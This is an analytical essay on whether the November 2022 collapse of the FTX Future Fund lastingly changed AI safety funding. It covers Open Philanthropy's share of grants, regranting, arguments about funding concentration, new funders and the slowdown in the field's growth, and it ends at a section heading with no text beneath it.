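# Whether the FTX collapse lastingly changed the AI safety field

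## FTX's money for AI safety and how it vanished

The AI safety field tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction, through technical research, policy, governance and advocacy. Outside the AI companies, most of its funding has come from a few charitable donors. One of the newest and fastest-spending was the Future Fund, a grant programme for the long-term future launched by the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund collapsed less than nine months after its launch, when FTX, worth $32 billion on paper, went bankrupt in November 2022.

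People in the field still disagree about whether the FTX collapse had lasting effects and about how much money there was. Published figures range from $20 million to $1 billion, mostly because they count different things.

### Who paid for AI safety before 2022

Much of AI safety's early money and many of its early staff came from effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing the most good with one's resources. EA funders use "longtermist" for causes that aim to protect the long-run future, chiefly AI safety and biosecurity.

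The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The second largest was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who made an early fortune with Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. About 40% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy, so it was not a fully separate source.

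Stephen McAleese estimated from grant records that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, SFF $53 million since 2019 and the LTFF $10 million since 2017. These totals include grants made after the FTX collapse, so they indicate the funders' relative sizes but not what each was giving in 2021. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, SFF's was $100,000 and the LTFF's was $25,000. In practice, a researcher who wanted six months' salary and a research group that wanted to double in size applied to different funders.

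### How the Future Fund gave its money

The FTX Foundation drew most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, who had set out to "earn to give", making as much money as possible in order to donate it. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also contributed. When the FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022, it had a team of four: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, who had come from Open Philanthropy, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The fund's areas of interest included AI, biological risks, economic growth, relations between great powers and EA itself.

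The team's main aim for the year was to test ways of giving money away at scale, and it was keenest on regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. The idea is that people with local knowledge see opportunities that a large funder misses. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the post that announced the scheme, described a first cohort of 21 people with budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April more than 100 people had budgets, some as small as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months. Regrantors sent recommendations to staff, who screened them for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and typically decided within 72 hours. By mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

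The fund also ran a more conventional open call, which let anyone apply for three weeks from 28 February. It received over 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them. The team had hoped to attract founders from outside its own circles but mostly did not. The applications it liked came largely from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the EA community. The team found the process slow and had no plans to repeat it soon.

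The team also made staff-led grants to projects it had found itself. These included its large grants, such as $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups.

The FTX Future Fund published a breakdown in June 2022, with rounded sums that do not add up exactly:

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI | AI total |
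|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

Only about 15% of the money went to AI, less than went to either biological risks ($30 million) or EA ($34 million). But some of the EA money paid for things that AI safety people used every day. For example, $2 million went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

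Regrantors made four out of five of the AI grants. The largest was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. The smaller grants included $37,500 for one person's AI safety research and more than twenty grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students' summer projects, most of them in AI safety. Across all causes, 119 of the 262 grants were below $50,000 and totalled only $2 million, while 41 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million. Counting the people who lost support would therefore give quite a different picture of the collapse from counting the dollars lost.

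The team also thought that other donors would have funded the best of its staff-led projects anyway, but that it would not have known about most of the regrants without the regrantors. If that is right, the small, scattered grants were the hardest part of the programme to replace. But this was the fund's own judgement after four months, and the LTFF, which had long made similar grants, may have known about projects that the fund's staff did not.

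### Money paid, money promised, money hoped for

At launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and hoped to give more, saying it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. The press sometimes reported the larger figure as a pledge. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, wrote that the fund had promised to give away as much as $1 billion a year. The American Bankruptcy Institute noted in a news summary that the fund never disclosed its endowment.

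Promises are better documented, though sources differ on the total. In June the fund reported $132 million in grants and investments and about $25 million more that it was likely to make soon, for a total of about $157 million. That is close to the $160 million in pledges that Kahn reported in November. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), an item from a crypto news service, gave a higher total as of 1 September, comprising over $160 million from the fund's staff and over $50 million from regrantors.

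The larger total is plausible. Excluding regrants, the June figure was about $100 million, so staff would have had to commit another $60 million over the summer, and up to $25 million of that was already in the pipeline. Regrants would have had to grow from $31 million to $50 million, well within their budget. ChainCatcher attributes its numbers to the fund, but its very short report is the only source for them. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than $160 million to $210 million for all causes.

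It is less clear how much of this money had reached recipients. The fund's totals for commitments do not separate completed transfers from instalments due later. Gamboa (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits put their donations to all causes at $190 million, but that figure includes givers other than the Future Fund and may cover more than one year.

The sums for AI safety alone are much smaller. The fund counted $20 million by June. McAleese used its grants database to estimate $32 million between February and August, leaving out anything after 1 August because many later donations had to be returned in the bankruptcy. The two figures are consistent because the second covers more months.

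*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the AI company that now makes the Claude models, as part of a $580 million funding round that Bankman-Fried led. FTX received shares, which its bankruptcy estate later sold, and Anthropic kept the money when FTX failed. The remaining $30 million or so matches both McAleese's estimate and the same item's figure for the Future Fund's AI safety money.

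The Future Fund's traceable grants for AI safety come to around $30 million, some of which may never have been paid. That is far less than $530 million or $1 billion, but it was substantial for the field. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and the Future Fund had reached two-thirds of that in its first half-year. If it had kept up that pace, it would have rivalled or overtaken the largest donor. The pace might not have lasted, though, because a new fund with a backlog of obvious projects may well spend fastest at the start.

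### November 2022

Early that month the news outlet CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November according to Fortune (2022), or on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to ABI. In their resignation letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business behind the money, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Grantees who had already received money began to fear that they would have to return it. Those who had planned around the fund's commitments had to look elsewhere, but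 few funders were open to new requests. Within days Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI safety, for what it hoped would be about a month. It kept its existing promises and still considered urgent cases, but it warned that it would raise its standard for funding proposals, partly because projects that had lost FTX's support would now be competing for its money and partly because its own assets had shrunk.

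Grant recipients had a legal reason to fear having to repay the money. In a clawback, a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money that the firm paid out before it failed. Gifts are especially vulnerable under American law because an estate can generally recover transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the firm was insolvent and got nothing of comparable value in return. The Future Fund made all its grants within that window. Many recipients also faced a moral question about keeping the money, since prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

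The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, decided early to give up its FTX grant. Its *Funding from FTX* announced that the $1.25 million belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside and intended to return it. It called this a particularly straightforward decision, because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. Someone who had been living on a stipend for six months was not in that position. Recipients still had reason to worry nearly a year later. While Bankman-Fried was on trial, FTX's new managers were looking at whether they could recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, according to Nover's *Hard Numbers*. For planning purposes, a grant in that situation was worse than no grant, because the recipient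 had the money but might have to repay it after spending it.

### What would make an effect lasting

None of this settles whether the collapse changed the field for good. An effect is lasting if it is still visible in 2026 and would not have happened without the collapse. A researcher who lost a grant in November 2022 and found another funder in the spring suffered real harm, but that harm does not meet the first condition. The second condition is harder to apply. Suppose that one donor still dominates AI safety funding in 2026. One donor also dominated it in 2021, so this would be an effect of the collapse only if the field would otherwise have moved away from relying on one donor.

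Four answers have serious support. Some people argue that the collapse deepened the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy by removing the only donor on course to match it. Others think the main harm was slower growth, just when AI was speeding up and extra researchers would have mattered most. A third group holds that losing easily obtained funding for independent research pushed talent into policy and AI companies. A fourth view is that the field recovered within a year or two, and may even have been better off without a donor who gave so fast and whose money turned out to belong to other people.

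## The case that the field became dependent on one funder

Anyone raising money for AI safety before 2022 depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. For a few months in 2022, FTX seemed to be becoming a second donor of similar size, but it collapsed that November. People who say the collapse deepened the field's dependence are more concerned about the loss of another major funder than about the lost grants. After the collapse, a research group that Open Philanthropy turned down had nowhere comparable to apply.

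### A rival in the making

The Future Fund was on course to rival Open Philanthropy, at least in dollars. Rhys Lindmark's *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (2022), written a few weeks after the fund's launch, made two rough projections of that year's longtermist grants. Both assumed $100 million from the Future Fund and $54 million from smaller donors. If Open Philanthropy doubled its longtermist grants to $200 million, the Future Fund would supply 28% of the total. If Open Philanthropy stayed at $100 million, the two funders would each supply 39%.

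*Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of grant databases, recorded $97 million in longtermist grants from the Future Fund by August of that year, against $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. These records understated Open Philanthropy's AI funding. Its downloadable database kept only one label per grant, so an AI grant of more than $13 million appeared only under "Longtermism", and one reader wrongly calculated that the Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI. Open Philanthropy also published its grants with a long delay.

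The full-year figures are less lopsided. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022 at $73 million and the Future Fund's at $32 million. But the Future Fund made its grants in about five months, a rate of about $77 million a year.

Some of Open Philanthropy's $73 million may have replaced FTX money. In November 2022 it gave ARC $1.25 million, exactly the amount of FTX money that ARC had decided to return. The same month it gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had also received FTX money. The grant records don't show whether either grant was meant as a replacement. If both were, the collapse left two prominent organisations with only one large donor in the field to turn to instead of two.

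The field would still have been fragile with two large donors. Jack Lewars, who then ran a charity that encourages people to donate, pointed out in the week of the collapse that two sources supplied about 85% of EA's expected funding, and that both depended on the price of two or three volatile assets. Open Philanthropy's pause that month showed that both could falter at once. The Future Fund was also not a fully independent judge of projects, since its chief executive came from Open Philanthropy and most of the applicants it liked came from the same community.

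### What a dominant funder can do to a field

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. A mine that is the only employer in a town, for example, can underpay its miners because they have nowhere else to work. In July 2026 Lewars, by then an adviser to major donors, applied the idea to Coefficient Giving and to GiveWell, which recommends and funds global health charities. He argued that two funders of Coefficient Giving's present size would be better than one twice as big. He considers funding too concentrated when nobody else could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one stopped funding it, and he thinks this is true of many grantees. Lewars acknowledges that he has a stake in this, because he sells advice to donors and manages a small fund.

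The analogy with a mine is imperfect because Coefficient Giving doesn't profit from paying grantees less, and it wants them to succeed. Researchers can also leave for AI companies, which pay well. A dominant funder's power lies mostly in deciding which projects exist outside those companies. Lewars sees five harms in this, and the evidence for them in AI safety is much stronger for some than for others.

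Dependence on one funder puts grantees' survival at risk, because a single programme officer, working under uncertainty, can in effect decide whether an organisation continues. Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is one adviser's anecdote, but it is what one would expect from organisations with no other source of comparable money.

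Open Philanthropy's blind spots are better documented. In September 2023 it had only one grantmaker, Ajeya Cotra, who worked mainly on technical AI safety. She said at the time that all its AI teams were understaffed and couldn't evaluate every plausible grant. Two years later the organisation conceded that it had been slow to act on its own view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. If the field had had several large funders, the others could have filled the gap. Instead, technical safety research went short of money because Open Philanthropy had too few staff to grant the money it had.

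A dominant funder is also a single point of failure. If its assets lost value or a scandal damaged its reputation, most of the field would suffer at once. Lewars notes that FTX's failure did great damage even though the FTX Foundation was a relatively small part of the EA funding system. The same failure at Coefficient Giving would do far more damage.

Grant size is also a problem, because a funder that assesses $100 million grants needs different procedures from one that gives out $100,000 to get a project started. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, lists 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million. Manifund itself, a platform where regrantors and donors fund projects in public, made 234 grants with $6 million, or about $26,000 each. One person runs its AI safety grantmaking, compared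 with about 70 at Coefficient Giving. The Future Fund's regranting served the small end of this range, and Open Philanthropy was badly placed to replace it.

The last harm Lewars lists is that the dominant funder sets the agenda. Smaller organisations tend to follow its view of which causes and groups deserve attention, so its mistakes spread. This is plausible but hard to measure, since a field might also agree with its largest funder because the funder is right. A second donor the size of the Future Fund would have reduced this harm only to the extent that its staff disagreed with Open Philanthropy's.

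### The largest funder's share, year by year

If the collapse made the field more dependent on one funder, Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding should have been higher after it than before. Nobody has published consistent figures for that share over time, but grant records allow a rough estimate.

| Year | Largest funder's share | Funders in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | at least 86% | Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF |
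| 2022 | 62% | The same three and the Future Fund |
| 2023 | 57% | Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF |
| 2024 | 57% | The same three, other nonprofits, AI company programmes and a US government programme |
| 2025 | 72% | Eight philanthropic funders |
| 2026 (expected) | 56% | The same eight, the OpenAI Foundation and two newcomers |

The figures up to 2024 are based on McAleese's data. The yearly totals behind his chart give about $91 million for 2021. Subtracting the amounts he lists for SFF and the LTFF in 2022 and early 2023 from their lifetime totals leaves at most $13 million from those two funds in 2021, and Open Philanthropy must have given the rest of the $91 million. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $73 million, the Future Fund $32 million, SFF $7 million and the LTFF $5 million. For 2023, he later estimated $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from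 the LTFF. His 2024 table lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy out of a total of $111.2 million.

The last two rows come from the summer 2026 version of Manifund's bulletin, which listed Coefficient Giving's share as $400 million of about $554 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion of about $1.8 billion in 2026.

These percentages are not all comparable, because the 2024 total includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI. If the 2024 total included only Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF, as the 2021 and 2023 totals do, the share for 2024 would be 79% instead of 57%.

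The sources also define AI safety differently. McAleese counts work aimed at reducing risks from very advanced AI, while the bulletin counts every published grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. That explains some of the apparent increase from $63.6 million to $400 million in one year, though Coefficient Giving did expand. Coefficient Giving's broad estimate of philanthropic funding for 2024 works out at $450 million to $750 million, at least four times McAleese's total.

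Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports a group that makes its own grants, or when one fund gives through another's platform. McAleese excluded Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid this, but the bulletin's figures include such overlaps.

Unpublished grants are probably a bigger problem. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a different compiler's update of the earlier tally, initially reported a steady fall in EA funding since 2022. The compiler withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing data. One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy's database lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were still missing from the count in Manifund's bulletin, the funder's 2025 share would be about 84%.

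The 2026 row is a shaky forecast. The bulletin's $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, comes from doubling six months of growth in a number on Longview's website. Its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is also an estimate and covers a broad "AI resilience" programme that includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 65%.

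### Did dependence deepen?

On the simplest reading, the field did not become more dependent on one funder after the collapse. Open Philanthropy's share of the money given by the three long-standing funders was at least 86% in 2021, 86% in 2022, 57% in 2023 and 79% in 2024. Single years are noisy because Open Philanthropy often records a grant for several years' work all at once, but its pooled share also fell, from about 86% across 2021 and 2022 to about 68% across 2023 and 2024. Adding the Future Fund's grants to the earlier period lowers Open Philanthropy's share before the collapse to about 73%, which is still higher than afterwards.

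The largest funder's share fell in 2023 in large part because Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its funding from $7 million to $30 million. It is unclear whether he gave more because FTX had collapsed, since public interest in AI risk was also rising quickly that year.

Open Philanthropy had other possible rivals besides the Future Fund. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Including those gifts lowers Open Philanthropy's minimum share for that year to about 71%. The same year the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, several times everything the Future Fund ever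 committed. Yet McAleese could find only about $5 million in AI safety grants from FLI for 2024. So the field still had another very large pot of money after FTX failed, but grantees didn't gain a second funder comparable to Open Philanthropy. A rival needs money, staff and a willingness to spend, and the Future Fund had all three for less than nine months.

A better version of the argument compares the field with what it would have become had the Future Fund survived. If the fund had kept giving $77 million a year to AI safety and nobody else had changed their plans, Open Philanthropy's share of funding in 2023 would have been about 30%, not 57%. That difference is the best evidence that the collapse made funding more concentrated at the time.

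Extending the comparison to 2026 is harder. To bring Coefficient Giving's share below half in 2025, the Future Fund would have needed to give nearly $250 million to AI safety that year, more than three times its 2022 pace. It might have done so, given its fast start and ambitious plans. But Open Philanthropy might also have directed its own money elsewhere if a second donor had been funding AI safety. This scenario also assumes that FTX had enough legitimate money to fund the grants, which it didn't.

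The field was about as dependent on one funder in 2021 as it has been since, and probably more so, so it is inaccurate to say that the collapse deepened this dependence. The field lost a chance to become less dependent, though nobody knows how long that chance would have lasted.

### Dependence inside a grantee's budget

A donor's share of a field's total funding can understate how much individual organisations rely on it. After advising on SFF's 2024 grants, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures. He thought it often supplied 80% of the budget of organisations that could get its money. Both estimates can be true because Good Ventures does not support every kind of work. If a donor supplies 60% of a field's money but funds only organisations that make up three-quarters of the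 field's budget, it provides 80% of their funding.

Lewars's test applies at this level. If an organisation that gets 80% of its budget from one source lost that money, its other donors would have to give five times as much to make up the difference. Whether that source provides 57% or 72% of the whole field's funding makes little difference to the organisation.

Published AI safety papers have acknowledged Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder. A project published in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It identified 2,328 as AI safety papers and searched their full text for known safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the LTFF in ten and FLI in eight.

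But those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Roughly 600 had a verified link to any of the safety organisations or funders on the project's list, and the proportion with such a link has been falling. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had one, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the project could retrieve. The search would have missed some links, including thanks deep in an appendix, and SFF mostly supports organisations, whose researchers may not name it in their papers. Much AI safety work also never goes to these conferences. Still, the count suggests that the groups dependent on Open Philanthropy are mainly the nonprofits that grew up around EA, and that academic research on AI safety, broadly defined, has grown largely without its funding.

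### The funder's own call for company

The dominant funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), agrees with much of this criticism. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) acknowledges that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and that other donors could correct their blind spots, such as the slow start on technical safety. Coefficient Giving welcomes the fact that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which has several donors, had already been supporting such work.

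Coefficient Giving also reported that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, which can limit how much the largest funder can give. Suppose a think tank won't take more than half of its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere. Good Ventures can then give at most $1 million, and each further dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give one more. Losing an outside donor can therefore cost such a group twice the donor's grant. Policy organisations have another reason to want a variety of funders, because their funders affect who will listen to them. For example, a European group benefits from having European donors, and a conservative group from having donors on the right.

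For these reasons, and because Good Ventures does not fund some areas at all, Coefficient Giving said that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the ones that only just clear its funding bar. If that is even roughly right, the concentration of funding was leaving very good projects short of money three years after FTX failed. But the estimate comes from an organisation that was trying to attract donors and published no calculation to support it.

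Open Philanthropy had begun to loosen some ties earlier. In 2023 two of its staff stepped down or prepared to step down as chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund for EA projects. It also replaced its direct support for each fund with a promise to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. These changes made the LTFF more independent but left it with less money. In September 2023 it expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month for the next six months. By 2026, according to Manifund's bulletin, the LTFF was granting about $3 million a year and applicants might face delays.

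### The funders that came after FTX

Five new grantmakers launched in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, though not all were devoted to AI safety. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, less than a third of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety in its first five months. Some revived the Future Fund's methods. Manifund began a regranting programme, and Lightspeed Grants offered $5 million in a first round meant to move fast. AISTOF, started the same year by JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, has raised about $30 million in three years.

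AI companies also began to fund outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, has support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants that December. This money doesn't come from Good Ventures, but a group that wants to criticise the companies may not want to depend on it.

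Counting new funds exaggerates the number of new donors. Tallinn was the main backer of SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and he also contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Lightcone Commons, a grant process announced in 2026, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, among others. New funds still help grantees, because different people read their applications, but they do much less to protect the field if a major donor's fortune is lost.

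Most of the older alternatives stayed small beside Coefficient Giving. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that SFF recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, of which 86%, or some $29 million, went to AI. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants that year were more than ten times as large. No other funder came close before 2026. If the bulletin's forecasts hold, Longview will direct about a third as much as Coefficient Giving that year, and the OpenAI Foundation will give a quarter as much. Lewars's statement that Coefficient Giving outspends almost every other AI safety funder at least tenfold was fair for most of the list in 2025, but it no longer fits the largest other funders.

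For about three years after FTX collapsed, a group that needed several million dollars a year had few possible funders besides Open Philanthropy and, for smaller sums, SFF. The options widened in 2026 in large part because of wealth from AI companies, which would probably have arrived whether or not FTX had failed.

### What more funders would cost

Having several large funders would also cause problems. Two might unknowingly pay for the same project. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations would probably hire them away from existing ones. Inexperienced grantmakers would have to learn on the job and would make worse grants for a while. Applicants would also have more forms to fill in. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 announcement of a public funding database, said that every funder pieces together the same map of the field and every grantee tells each funder the same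 story. Shared records could reduce this duplication without putting one organisation in charge.

A more serious worry is the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the one most optimistic about a plan decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose a project would do harm, and each funder, judging independently, has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that it gets funded is 10% with one funder, 41% with five, and 79% with fifteen. In AI safety, such a project might be research that turns out to speed up dangerous capabilities, or a clumsy campaign that turns lawmakers against regulation.

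By the same arithmetic, having several funders helps good projects that are easy to misjudge. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting such a project, five independent funders would all reject it only about once in 400 cases. Whether more funders are better depends on how common each type of project is and how much is at stake. The case for many funders is strong where a bad grant would only waste money, and weaker where it could do lasting damage.

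Lewars answers that AI safety would have at most about fifteen large funders, who could share their assessments and defer to one another when most of them thought a project harmful. A lone funder has no peers to talk it out of a bad decision. This seems right, but the more funders defer to one another, the less independent their judgements become, and independence was the reason for wanting several of them. The Future Fund's regranting had gone much further towards independence, with only a quick staff check to stop an optimistic regrantor from making a harmful grant.

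## The case that growth slowed when it mattered most

A short-lived increase in funding can leave a field worse off than no increase, because the people it attracted still need funding. In spring 2026 a commenter on an effective altruism forum wrote that funding for AI safety seemed to double in 2022, and many people quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations, but the money disappeared a few months later. By the commenter's account, funding fell back to its old level while far more people were competing for it, so the bar for getting funded ended up much higher than before FTX. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career sacrifices that only made sense with FTX's money.

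The bar for funding can end up higher after a donor leaves than it was before the donor arrived. Suppose funders can support 60 of 100 good applicants. A new donor doubles the money, and the news attracts another 50 applicants, so funders can support 120 of 150, or 80%. If the donor then leaves, funders can again support only 60 people, which is now 40% of applicants.

If the FTX collapse did slow the field's growth, it did so at a terrible time. ChatGPT came out the same month, and the field could not pay many of the people who wanted to join just as the public was starting to take AI risk seriously.

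### A queue that outgrew the money

By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. It had also granted up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. But it had made only 76 AI grants in all, so the claim that "hundreds" of people were stranded is plausible only if it includes students and people who changed careers in the hope of a grant, and nobody has counted them.

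Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) give a better idea of the demand for funding. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's departing chair, Asya Bergal. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, so demand kept rising after FTX failed. Some of the new applicants had presumably lost FTX money and others had become interested in AI, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

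But funding fell in 2023. By McAleese's figures, the Future Fund and the three long-standing funders together gave AI safety about $117 million in 2022. In 2023 the three long-standing funders by themselves gave about $80 million, somewhat less than in 2021. This roughly matches the forum commenter's memory that funding returned to its old level.

Both of the funders that published details raised their bars for funding. In early 2023 Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, in tiers. It decided to fund only the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions. Its best guess was that only about 55% of its own recent grantmaking, measured in dollars, would have met the new bar. It attributed the change to the loss of other funding and the growth of the community, the same two causes the forum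 commenter gave.

However, Open Philanthropy also expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. It had based its budget on how much it could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. Even if it had roughly doubled its spending, the money would have lasted about 20 years. So the largest funder could have spent more but chose to save the money for later.

The LTFF had no such reserves. Its new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022, and in 2023 it also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that cleared it. One person who applied at the end of April reported hearing nothing for four months, despite two emails.

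In August 2023 EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, calculated that the fund could usefully spend $1 million a month but would take in only $360,000, a shortfall of $640,000. An emergency appeal then raised about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching scheme tripled. That September Linch Zhang (2023), one of the fund's managers, reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month remaining after the appeal and match. Zhang thought the LTFF was "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it could still make good grants with more money. By late December donors had used up the match.

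A gap of $450,000 a month comes to $2.7 million over six months. The LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023 was about $35,000, so that money would have funded roughly 80 grants, not all of them for AI safety. That is a noticeable but not crippling loss for a field of about 400 people.

The rejected projects may have been unusually good. In the LTFF's fundraising appeal, Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, described the next $1.3 million of grants as "among the best historical grant opportunities" of his time there. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications, far more than the fund could afford. Fund managers seeking donations have an incentive to overpraise their applicants, but Habryka volunteered that he had reservations about the LTFF and doubted the value of giving it much more than $2 million.

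He was thinking of the many applicants who had just finished MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and needed money to continue the research they had started there. A funding shortage at this stage is wasteful because the field has already paid to train these people.

Applicants had few other sources of funding. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session hosted by Zhang, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker said that Open Philanthropy had no open application process for technical AI safety research at the time. Only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's better applicants had also applied there. The new funds also received requests for far more money than they had. Ville and Jona, in a 2023 overview of EA funding, reported that some 600 applicants to Lightspeed Grants had asked for about $150 million, when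 the fund had $5 million to give. Those figures don't show how many of the projects deserved money, since anyone can ask for any amount.

The LTFF's managers blamed the drop in donations largely on the FTX crash and the funding gaps it left at other organisations, and partly on a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Other evidence weakens the link to FTX. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023, about eight months after the collapse, that grantmakers had gone from lacking good projects to lacking money within "the past month or two". A gradual rise in funding applications as AI became famous fits this timing at least as well as the sudden loss of a donor.

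### The grantmakers who disappeared with the money

Some people think the loss of the Future Fund's money mattered less than the loss of its unusual system for finding, judging and approving projects. Besides its own staff and about 100 regrantors, the Fund had recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could submit proposals on a short form and expect some deference. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than 150 people lost a reason to look for projects worth funding.

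The surviving funders had few grantmaking staff. According to a discussion Zhang hosted in September 2023, the LTFF had about 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff making some 250 grants a year. Open Philanthropy still had only Ajeya Cotra working full-time on technical safety grants. Decisions were also slower. Zhang reported that the LTFF took a median of about one month and an average of two months, compared with the Future Fund's 72 hours.

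This headcount overstates FTX's contribution, though. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so roughly 50 people had made all the regrants. They worked part-time, and although they lost their budgets in the bankruptcy, they kept their contacts and judgement. Zhang had been a Future Fund regrantor while also working for the LTFF, according to a founder of the prediction-market company Manifold who posts as akrolsmir. In 2023 Zhang was spending over half of his working time on EA Funds.

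The fund's team was also small, with five people by June. Its chief executive had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, so some of the fund's grantmaking capacity came from an existing funder and was not new to the field.

The field did lose a quick way to make many small funding decisions. The FTX Future Fund found that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as its open call. It also thought it would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors. It reached these conclusions after only a few months, too early to know whether the projects were any good. But the field had very few professional grantmakers, so losing a method that used so little of their time probably did more harm than one would guess from the dollar figures.

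### Were funders short of money or short of staff?

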